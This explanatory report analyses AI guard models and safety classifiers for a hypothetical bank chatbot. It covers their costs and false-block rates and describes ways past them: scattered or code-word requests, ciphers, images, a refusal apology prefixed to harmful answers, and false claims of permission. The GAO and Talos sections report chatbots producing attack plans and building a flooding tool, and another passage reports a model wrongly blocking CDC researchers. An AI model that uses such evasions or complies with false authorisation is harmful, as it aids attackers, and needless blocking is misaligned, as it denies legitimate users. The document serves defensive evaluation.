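Cunningham and colleagues found two ways past this arrangement. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a harmless text and have the model reassemble them. An attacker could also have the model answer in code words, which a classifier without access to the request did not flag. These attacks also made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other.

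The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and the answer together while the model is still writing. It needed 50% more computing than the older pair. To reduce that, they put a linear probe in front of the exchange classifier, like the one Cao and colleagues used to study weakened refusals. The probe adds almost no computing because it uses hidden states that the main model calculates anyway. It scores every token and averages the scores over recent tokens, so that one odd word cannot stop an answer.

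Training the probe was difficult because each example had a single label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe towards scoring that sentence at 50% in both. The researchers weighted the error at each token in proportion to *e* raised to the power of the averaged score. A harmless opening with a low score then counts for little, while a high score in a harmless exchange counts heavily. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the best version of the probe let about 1.4% succeed.

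If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This combination worked better than two separate classifiers, probably because the probe's mistakes were less similar to the classifier's. For a month starting December 1, 2025, the researchers ran the system on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see what the system would block. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests.

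They also paid people to attack each version. The table counts the serious jailbreaks, meaning those that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing, compared with the older pair | Real queries refused | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
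| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The newest system clearly saves computing. If the older pair still added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, the newest system would add less than 1%. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker because the counts are small. If it were no more robust than the oldest system, its testers would have found 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No tester found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in that much detail. However, experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found jailbreaks that worked across the questions against the third system in the table.

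Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older pair refused only 0.073%, so the improvement in refusals is smaller than this comparison suggests. The rate is still very low. Nearly all real queries are harmless, so the false positive rate cannot be much higher than 0.05%, and the bank would see about 50 wrong blocks a day. But these classifiers screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary users ask about, whereas fraud is much closer to what a bank's customers discuss every day.

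Filters for computer security face a similar overlap, since attackers and defenders use the same skills. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this one known technique, and the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

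When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model usually answers instead. The newer Fable 5.2 uses the same arrangement, and classifiers check every request to it. Anthropic reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but more frequent blocks than for Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI added similar checks to GPT-5.6. Activation classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while it is being written, and other systems look for suspicious patterns across several conversations. OpenAI reports that the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. The increase could come from catching more misuse, turning away more honest users, or both. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can inconvenience users and lets ChatGPT users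 retry a blocked request with a less capable model.

Outside tests give some idea of how many harmful requests are caught. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio writes in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the best systems refuse over 90% of high-risk biology requests by combining the model's own refusals with filters. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless requests. It also found that scores changed from one day to the next, which is evidence that companies keep adjusting their filters, so a published figure can quickly go out of date.

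A bank that uses one of these models also gets the laboratory's filters, but they may not cover its main problem. Anthropic lists fraud and scams as outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers unless they involve malware. Separate classifiers block some of the out-of-scope activities, but the bank still has reason to add its own guard.

### Ten guards on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models that anyone can download on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that the guard models may have learned the style of public tests, or even been trained on the same prompts.

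However, the two sets also contain different proportions of harmless prompts. By the study's totals, the public set has 500 harmless prompts, or 38%, while the new set has only ten, or 7%. A guard that let everything through would therefore score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a fall of 31 points that has nothing to do with novelty. (The rows of Young's dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, but the reported scores fit the stated total of 1,445.)

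The published figures are detailed enough to separate the harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, which is 767. On the new prompts it was right 49 times. At most ten of those can have been harmless prompts, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful ones, or 29% to 36%. The rest of the 767 were public prompts, about 90% of the 800 in that set. The same calculation for five other guards gives:

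| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90% to 91% | 29% to 36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82% to 83% | 43% to 50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48% to 49% | 22% to 30% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58% to 59% | 47% to 55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49% to 51% | 46% to 53% |
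| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21% to 22% | 19% to 27% |

Qwen3Guard did get much worse on the new prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent 26-point drop comes almost entirely from a change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young praises for coping best with new prompts, may not have got worse at all, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and let through only 66% of the harmless ones.

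The new prompts also differ in style from the public ones, many of which ask outright for something harmful. Young's often sound like ordinary office questions. In one, the writer claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get into the supplier database. Another asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving access). A guard that allows the second question may well be right, even though the annotators agreed closely on their labels. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of Qwen3Guard's fall comes from memorised test prompts and how much from subtler requests. Young acknowledges that the study does not prove the guards were trained on the public prompts.

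A bank should worry about polite, businesslike requests, because the ten guards labelled prompts with a corporate framing "safe" 87.3% of the time on average. There were only 28 such prompts, all in English and each sent as a single message.

Some guards also sometimes failed to give a usable verdict. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts, explicitly allowed 12.5%, and did neither for more than a third. In 11.1% of its responses it began to answer the prompt instead of classifying it, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6%. If the bank's software blocks a message only when the guard writes "unsafe", it will let through every message that gets no verdict. The software should let a message through only when the guard clearly answers "safe", and it should never show the guard's own text to a customer.

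### Missed harm and false blocks across 18 guards

*TRACE*, by Wu and colleagues, tests how well guards detect unsafe requests, reasoning and answers. The harmful requests came from a test collection that includes jailbreaks, and the harmless ones came from real conversations. Four models, two of them altered to suppress refusals, responded to the requests with reasoning and an answer. Three large language models labelled each part as safe or unsafe by majority vote. The guards' average F1 score was 75.8% on requests, 70.5% on answers and 66.3% on reasoning. The reasoning matters if the application displays it, because a model sometimes works out a harmful plan there before refusing in its answer.

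PolyGuard-8B had the best balance on requests, missing 9.6% of the harmful ones and blocking 9.1% of the harmless ones. On answers, YuFeng-XGuard-8B missed 10.6% of the harmful ones and blocked 14.8% of the harmless ones. Most other guards were clearly worse on one of these two errors. For example, Google's ShieldGemma models blocked too much harmless content, while WildGuard and the newer large LlamaGuard models missed too much harmful content.

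At PolyGuard's rates, the bank's guard would stop about 90 harmful requests a day and block about 9,100 harmless ones. Questions about opening hours and card fees are probably easier to recognise as harmless than the conversations in the test, but the false positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold for half of the blocked requests to be harmful.

The same guard can look strict in one study and lenient in another. In Young's test, the two ShieldGemma models passed 94% to 96% of harmless prompts and missed more than half of the harmful ones, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found. The two studies used different test prompts and may have used different instructions around them. When Young tried seven instruction templates, ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point. The bank therefore has to test a guard with the template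 and threshold it will use in practice.

The guards performed worst on encoded requests. PolyGuard-8B's F1 score on requests fell from 91.2% to 4.6% when attackers rewrote them with a simple cipher or a standard computer encoding. The guards also did badly on the resulting answers.

### How a refusal phrase can hide a harmful answer

A guard that checks answers can also wrongly learn from its training data that an apology, as in a refusal, means the rest of the answer is safe. To collect this data, researchers often take harmless answers from models that refuse harmful requests and harmful answers from models that don't. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that one such dataset, WildGuardMix, has 21,286 answers to harmful requests, and that all 10,651 refusals among them had the label "unharmful".

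The researchers added a sentence such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to the beginning of each of 282 harmful answers and left the harmful text unchanged. The table gives the share of all 282 answers for which at least one of three added sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

| Guard | With a refusal sentence | With another sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
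| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard caught only 67.4% of the harmful answers without the apology. Adding that one sentence lowered the rate to about 30%, assuming it didn't also lead WildGuard to catch answers it had previously missed. The apology also worked in the middle or at the end of the answer, and in some tests its effect was stronger there than at the start.

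The two guards at the bottom of the table were trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it. Its makers added 5,200 safe answers that refuse and also explain the danger or offer other help. This supports the idea that the training data causes the shortcut, although the guards also differ in other ways.

Feng and colleagues also reduced the problem without retraining, by suppressing a small number of components inside each guard that carried the shortcut. Across seven guards, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and the guards still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before. The bank could do this only with a guard whose weights it can edit. With any other guard, it can still test for the shortcut by putting an apology in front of some harmful answers and checking whether the verdict changes.

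### How much does the guard add?

When a protected application refuses a harmful request, either the guard blocked it or the main model refused. Zhang, Guan and colleagues counted the two separately, which is easy for a tester because a guard that blocks a request replaces the model's answer with a fixed message. They sent 100 harmful requests at a time to two open models protected by WildGuard and varied only what the guard received.

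| What the guard received | Guard's blocks | Model's own refusals | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless sentence, with the harmful request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The encoded request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The original request, before encoding | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row cannot occur in a real application, because an attacker does not supply the plain version of an encoded request. It can occur in a test if the testing program gives the guard the wrong text, a fault that Zhang, Guan and colleagues found in published testing programs. When one other defence received only what an attacker would send, its largest measured benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3.

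The case in the first row can easily happen at the bank, because its customers upload photographs of letters. In a separate test, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests when they were sent as text and none when they were sent as pictures of text. The application never passed it the pictures, so it blocked none of the harmless ones either. A guard that accepts images blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests in each form.

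A guard that catches every harmful request may still add little if the model already refuses most of them. Without any guard, the model in that test complied with only 3 of the 100 text requests, so WildGuard's 100 blocks prevented at most three harmful answers. Pixtral-12B, a model that refuses less, gave harmful answers to 60 of 100 requests sent as images. The guard that accepts images lowered this to 2, while the two text-only guards left it at 59 and 61. A bank whose own fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals therefore has more to gain from a guard. To find out how much, it has to send the same harmful requests with the guard on and off, in the form its customers would use, whether text or images.

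## What do prompting, fine-tuning and safeguards cost?

For an application like the bank's, tokens may no longer be the largest expense. At late-2026 prices, including ten examples in every prompt can cost the bank as little as $1 a day, while a guard that wrongly blocks one customer in a hundred could easily cost it $1,000. Fine-tuning can still save money, mainly when it lets the bank replace a large model with a very small one.

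### The price of a request

Providers charge for input and output tokens at different prices. OpenAI also has a lower price for cached input, which is text that it has processed recently and doesn't have to process again. The cost of a request is then

attempts × (new input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price) + guard calls

If 5% of requests need a second attempt, for example because the answer was in the wrong format, the average number of attempts per request is 1.05.

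Other costs don't depend on the number of requests. Staff have to label training messages, developers have to train and test the model, and someone has to run the servers if the bank hosts the model itself. The bank has to repeat some of this work whenever a provider retires a model.

Output tokens cost more than input tokens. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.1 Terra, one of the company's cheaper models, at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 150-token reply costs as much as a 750-token prompt. In *MO-CAPO*, Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026) criticize methods that measure a prompt's cost only by its length, because models that reason before answering can produce a lot of output.

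### Ten examples or a fine-tuned model?

Consider the bank's input alone, at $1 per million tokens. With a 300-token prompt, 100,000 requests use 30 million tokens and cost $30 a day. Ten examples of 100 tokens each raise that to $130. If fine-tuning costs $5,000 and makes the examples unnecessary, it saves $100 a day and pays for itself in 50 days:

days to recover the cost = fixed cost / daily saving

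The training itself would account for very little of the $5,000. OpenAI charges its remaining fine-tuning customers $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1. Three passes through 5,000 messages of 100 tokens each come to 1.5 million tokens, which would cost $37.50.

Fine-tuning can also take less computation than prompting when there are many requests. *MELABenchv1* (Micallef and Borg, 2025) compared small fine-tuned models with larger prompted ones on tasks in Maltese. Training a classifier with 126 million parameters took about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations on average, while the best prompted model, Aya-101, needed about 5.8 × 10¹² for a single request. By those figures, the classifier's total computation, including training, falls below Aya-101's after about 2,650 requests, which the bank receives in under 40 minutes.

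Most of the $5,000 would therefore pay for people's time. At 200 messages an hour, labelling 5,000 messages takes 25 hours, and someone still has to check the labels, write the tests and measure refusals again after training.

### Cached prompts

The 50-day estimate assumes the bank pays full price to send the same ten examples 100,000 times a day. With prompt caching, the provider stores its intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins with exactly the same text. The bank should therefore put its instructions and examples first and the customer's message last.

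Storing the text for 30 minutes with GPT-6.1 Terra costs $1.25 per million tokens, slightly more than ordinary input. The bank would rarely pay this, because it receives more than one request a second on average. The table shows what the ten examples cost at OpenAI's list prices, and how long the bank would take to recover $5,000 by removing them.

| Model | Examples per day, full price | Examples per day, cached | Days to recover $5,000, full price | Days to recover $5,000, cached |
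|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $800 | $40 | 6 | 125 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $200 | $10 | 25 | 500 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $100 | $5 | 50 | 1,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $10 | $1 | 500 | 5,000 |

Caching works only if the examples stay the same. If the bank's software picks the examples most similar to each message, which can improve accuracy, the text changes with every request and the bank pays full price for it. With GPT-6.1 Terra, choosing examples this way would cost $95 a day more than using fixed ones.

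### Surcharges and retired models

The table understates the cost of fine-tuning because it assumes that a fine-tuned model costs no more per token than the original. It is also hypothetical, since the newer version of OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists fine-tuning prices only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 costs $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. PE Collective's *OpenAI API Pricing* (2026) lists $2 and $8 for the ordinary version, and $0.50 for cached input. The surcharge is therefore 50%, and the bank would pay it on every prompt and reply.

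If the model writes only a ten-token label, ordinary GPT-4.1 with cached examples would cost the bank $118 a day and the fine-tuned version $102. Saving $16 a day, the bank would recover $5,000 in 313 days. If the model writes 150-token replies, the ordinary version costs $230 a day and the fine-tuned one $270, so fine-tuning never pays for itself.

Neither version has 313 days left, because OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and all its fine-tuned versions on January 14, 2027. A model trained on December 5, 2026 could run for 40 days. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. With all ten examples in the prompt, no caching and a ten-token label, Luna would cost the bank $13.50 a day, about an eighth of what the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would cost. Microsoft offered fine-tuning for GPT-4o but plans to retire deployed versions of it on March 31, 2027.

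OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it announced GPT-4.1's retirement only three months ahead. When a model is retired, a bank that uses only prompts has to move to another model. It can keep its instructions and examples but has to test them again, because a prompt that works well with one model often doesn't with another. A bank that has fine-tuned the retired model can keep its labelled messages but has to repeat both the training and the tests. A bank can avoid a forced move by running a model whose weights it has downloaded.

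### Is it cheaper to ask for reasoning or to add examples?

Adding examples to a prompt can improve it, and so can asking the model to reason first. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on seven benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and medicine. Two of the methods tested asked the model to reason and also searched automatically for up to three good examples. One of these also rewrote the instructions.

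| Prompt | Average accuracy | Tokens added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark prompt | 60.5% | 0 |
| Structured prompt, no examples | 61.4% | 138 |
| Structured prompt, no examples, step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% | 164 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with automatically chosen examples | 66.3% | 1,741 to 1,816 |

Aali and colleagues concluded that the step-by-step prompt without examples was the most cost-effective. At $1 per million tokens, its additional text would cost the bank about $16 a day, compared with $174 to $182 for the prompts with chosen examples. Even the most expensive search for examples cost less than $10.

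However, they counted only prompt tokens. If reasoning makes each answer 100 tokens longer, the bank pays another $50 a day at GPT-6.1 Terra's output price. The longer prompts also asked for reasoning, so this doesn't favour them, but it does make step-by-step prompts more expensive relative to a plain one. Caching also shrinks the step-by-step prompts' cost advantage over prompts with examples, because 1,741 cached tokens would cost the bank only about $9 a day.

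The improvement is also smaller for models that already reason. o3 Mini scored 72.7% with the step-by-step prompt and 73.2% with the structured prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. Sorting messages rarely requires long reasoning, so the bank should check that the extra output improves accuracy before paying for it.

### How much does a small classifier save?

The financial case for fine-tuning is stronger when the fine-tuned model is much smaller than the prompted one. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three small classifiers (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) with two prompted models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The four tasks were labelling long film reviews and short film-review phrases as positive or negative, news articles by topic, and encyclopedia entries by type. Valdes Gonzalez ran every test three times and used prices from January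 2026. The table gives F1 scores and the price of a million requests, using prompts without examples for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Task | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 92.7, $12 | 94.8, $33 | 96.1, $843 | 96.5, $1,175 |
| Short review phrases (SST-2) | 93.5, $5 | 93.6, $7 | 87.0, $192 | 91.8, $327 |
| News topics (AG News) | 94.1, $6 | 94.6, $10 | 87.9, $276 | 91.4, $441 |
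| Encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) | 99.4, $7 | 99.3, $11 | 96.1, $463 | 98.8, $752 |

The prompted models scored highest only on long reviews. Adding one example per category raised Claude's score on short phrases to 94.4, matching BERT's, but lowered its score on news and encyclopedia entries. The examples also made requests about two to four times as expensive.

Valdes Gonzalez concludes that the classifiers' cost and delay were about 10 to 100 times lower. The results support this for cost, since the classifiers were about 25 to 380 times cheaper, but not for delay. The typical request was at most 14 times faster, and on long reviews BERT and RoBERTa were slower than GPT-4o, probably because they ran on two ordinary processor cores.

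The classifiers learned from 25,000 to 560,000 labelled texts, far more than the bank has. The prices exclude training and assume that the bank pays for a server only while it is processing a request. Sorting 100,000 short messages a day with DistilBERT costs about 50 cents. Keeping the server on all day would cost about $4.60 at the same rates. GPT-4o would cost $19 a day and Claude $33, close to the $25 that Rodrigues and Vas's figures imply for a smaller Claude model.

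GPT-6 Luna costs 96% less per input token than GPT-4o did. Valdes Gonzalez expected the conclusion to hold after moderate price cuts, but this cut is larger. If Luna used as many tokens as GPT-4o and wrote no reasoning, classifying a million short review phrases would cost $7.80, one cent more than with BERT. Classifiers like BERT may still be faster and more accurate, but they are no longer much cheaper for short texts.

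### Hosting a model or paying per token

A bank that wants a larger open model has to buy or rent more powerful hardware. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, calculated how soon nine open models would pay for their hardware:

months to break even = hardware cost / (provider's monthly bill − monthly electricity cost)

The provider's bill is the price of the same number of tokens from a commercial model. The times ranged from 0.3 months for a small model replacing Claude 4 Opus to 69.3 months for the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 replacing GPT-5.

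The estimates favour hosting. They assume the hardware runs at full capacity throughout working hours, and they leave out staff and maintenance. They also assume twice as many output tokens as input tokens. The bank's prompts are longer than its replies, so its bill from a provider would be lower and the hardware would take longer to pay for itself.

Prices have also changed since the study. According to Pan and colleagues, EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion parameters, can run on a $2,000 graphics card. The equivalent tokens from GPT-5 would cost about $897 a month, compared with $15 for the electricity to run the card, so the card would pay for itself in 2.3 months. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, the same tokens cost about $46 a month, and the card would take more than five years to pay for itself.

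The bank may still prefer to host a model itself so that customers' data stays on its own computers. It could also pay a provider to process the data in a particular region. OpenAI charges 10% more for this on its recent models.

### What falling prices do to the break-even point

These changes are part of a wider trend. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the graduate-level questions in GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question (quoted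 in Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*).

How fast costs fall depends on the task and on how researchers measure the decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on another. The cost of sorting bank messages may fall at a different rate. The trend also applies to a fixed level of performance, so a company that always buys the best model saves much less. For instance, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-6 Astra.

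Falling prices count against fine-tuning because the bank pays for it at the start, while the savings shrink over time. If the daily saving falls smoothly by a factor of 13 a year, then

total saving after *t* days = (first day's saving / *k*) × (1 − *e*⁻ᵏᵗ)

where *k* = ln(13) / 365, or about 0.007. A saving that starts at $100 a day recovers $5,000 in 62 days instead of 50. If caching has already reduced the saving to $5 a day, the total never exceeds about $710, however long the bank waits. To recover $5,000 at all, the saving has to start above $35 a day.

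In practice, the bank's price falls in steps, each time it switches to a cheaper model. Each switch requires new tests, so the bank will not switch every time a cheaper model appears. But before paying for fine-tuning, it should compare the cost with that of the cheapest model that would do the job, as well as with its current bill.

### Why the slowest requests matter

Delay also matters, and the median describes only the typical request. The 99th percentile is the time exceeded by the slowest 1% of requests, or 1,000 requests a day for the bank. The table gives the median and 99th percentile, in seconds, from Valdes Gonzalez's tests without examples.

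| Task | DistilBERT, median / 99th percentile | GPT-4o, median / 99th percentile | Claude Sonnet 4.5, median / 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 0.23 / 0.66 | 0.34 / 0.90 | 1.31 / 2.57 |
| Short review phrases | 0.10 / 0.14 | 0.38 / 1.06 | 1.39 / 2.76 |
| News topics | 0.11 / 0.52 | 0.41 / 1.25 | 1.43 / 4.55 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 0.13 / 0.31 | 0.41 / 0.93 | 1.13 / 2.39 |

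The median response time can improve while the slowest requests get slower. When the prompts for news topics included examples, Claude's median fell to 1.00 second, but its 99th percentile rose to 5.76 seconds. The examples may explain little of this change, because response times also depend on the network and on how busy the provider is.

Slow requests become more common when an application makes several calls in a row. If a request guard, the main model and an answer guard are each slow 1% of the time, independently of one another, about 3% of customers (1 − 0.99³) wait for at least one slow call. Slow calls can also increase the bill, because the bank may pay for both attempts if its software times out after two seconds and retries.

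Providers also charge different rates depending on speed. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for its "Ultrafast" service with GPT-6.2 Sol, rising to six times from March 2027. It charges 40% less than standard for background requests that can wait up to eight hours. The bank could use that discount to sort scanned letters overnight, but not to answer customers in a chat window.

### What a guard adds

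The delay a guard adds depends on how the developer arranges the calls. If the guard checks the request before the main model starts, the two delays add up. If both start together and the application holds the answer back until the guard has finished, the customer waits only for the slower of the two. With this second arrangement, the bank pays for the main model's call even when the guard blocks the request, and it must not let the model freeze a card or take any other action until the guard has approved the request. A guard that checks the whole answer always adds its full delay, because it can't start until the answer is complete.

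Valdes Gonzalez's small classifiers had a median delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds on short texts. They sorted texts by topic or sentiment, but a guard of the same size should take roughly as long, because it does about the same amount of computing for a text of the same length. A guard built by prompting a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5 would usually take more than a second.

The computing overhead also varies, from 23.7% for Anthropic's first published filters to probably less than 1% for its newest design. The bank could copy the newest design only with a model it runs itself, because its first stage reads the main model's hidden states.

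The bank can calculate the cost of a prompted guard on a commercial model from the tokens it reads and writes. A guard based on GPT-6 Luna that reads a 500-token policy and a 50-token message, then writes a five-token verdict, would cost $5.75 a day without caching. A second guard that also reads a 150-token answer would cost $7.25, for a total of $13 a day. If each guard wrote 200 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, the total would rise to $33.

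### The price of a wrong block

Wrongly blocking customers can cost much more than those sums. If one in five blocked customers phones the bank and a call costs $5, each wrong block costs $1 on average, before counting customers who leave. The bank would then lose about $999 a day at a false positive rate of 1%, and about $50 a day at 0.05%, the rate that Anthropic reached for its narrow set of topics. A cheaper guard that saves a few dollars a day is therefore a poor choice if it blocks more honest customers.

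The bank also has to estimate what the guard prevents. The main model refuses many harmful requests by itself, so only the answers it would otherwise have given count:

break-even loss per harmful answer = (guard's running cost + cost of wrong blocks) / harmful answers prevented

Suppose the model would answer 10 of the day's 100 harmful requests and the two guards together stop nine of those answers. At a false positive rate of 1%, the guards are worth their cost only if each harmful answer would cost the bank and its customers more than about $112 on average. At 0.05%, the threshold is $7. A successful scam can cost far more than either amount, but many harmful answers never lead to one.

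Sending blocked messages to an employee instead of ending the conversation helps honest customers, but the bank has to pay for the employee's time. If the guards flag 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones a day, and an employee needs two minutes to check each, the checks take about 36 hours of work a day. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, they would take less than five hours a day.

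## How are applications with safeguards still misused?

Many people who get past safeguards use no technical trick. Some falsely claim to have permission, while others send requests that each look acceptable on their own. Government tests and records from real attackers suggest that a determined user can often get help that a model should refuse, so the bank also has to limit what anyone can gain when its model and filters fail.

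The table sorts misuse by who acts and what they gain.

| Who acts | What they do | What they gain | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user | Gets help that the model should refuse | Forbidden text or instructions | A customer has the assistant write a message that imitates the bank |
| A user | Uses the application for unrelated work | A model that someone else pays for | A company sends its translation work through the support chat |
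| An outsider | Hides instructions in text the application reads | Some control over the application | An invoice contains an instruction to reveal recent payments |
| A thief | Steals data or the application's access key | Records to sell, or free use of the model | A criminal runs a scam with the bank's key |
| An organised group | Spreads a plan over many acceptable requests | Help with a plan that no single request reveals | Fraudsters learn how the bank checks identity, one question at a time |

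### Official tests of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic damage. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and tried to get workable plans from them. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that they tested each chatbot only once and that GAO did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan.

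All four chatbots produced a plan with specific targets in less than 12 hours. Each chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. The investigators judged the plans feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

Some safeguards acted too late. One company locked GAO's account only after its chatbot had provided the information, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026).

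The companies accepted that people can extract dangerous information from their products, but objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have returned the same material. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that GAO had used a paid US account, a type it considers less risky and moderates differently. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the test.

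The objection about the control group is fair, because without one nobody can tell how much time the chatbots saved. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new and argues that the chatbots turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The finding that the safeguards failed doesn't depend on a comparison group. If determined testers succeeded only half the time, they would get four successes out of four in about 6% of such tests (0.5⁴). But the result doesn't measure the share of harmful requests that a chatbot answers, because the investigators could keep trying.

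Chatbots differ more than GAO's result suggests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten of them. Eight helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%. But Claude was also one of the four chatbots that gave GAO a plan, so a model that usually refuses may still help someone who persists.

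Cisco researchers found in July 2026 that no model they tested fully resisted requests for information about biological weapons, as Constantin reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026). The article also describes the opposite error, in which Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

### What attackers' own records show

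Tests show what misuse is possible, but not what attackers usually do. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of real attackers' prompts. Many coding assistants log prompts on the user's computer, and some attackers had left these logs where the researchers could recover them.

Safeguards gave little protection on any of the platforms. Attackers usually claimed to own the system or to have permission to test it, and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding. Such claims work because the request can be legitimate. Companies pay security testers to attack their systems, and a model can't verify from the conversation whether a contract exists.

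One attacker with little knowledge of programming asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic, supposedly to test the defences of a home network, and the model built it. The model began to object, and kept objecting, when the conversation suggested that the attacker controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions belonging to other people, but by then the basic tool already worked.

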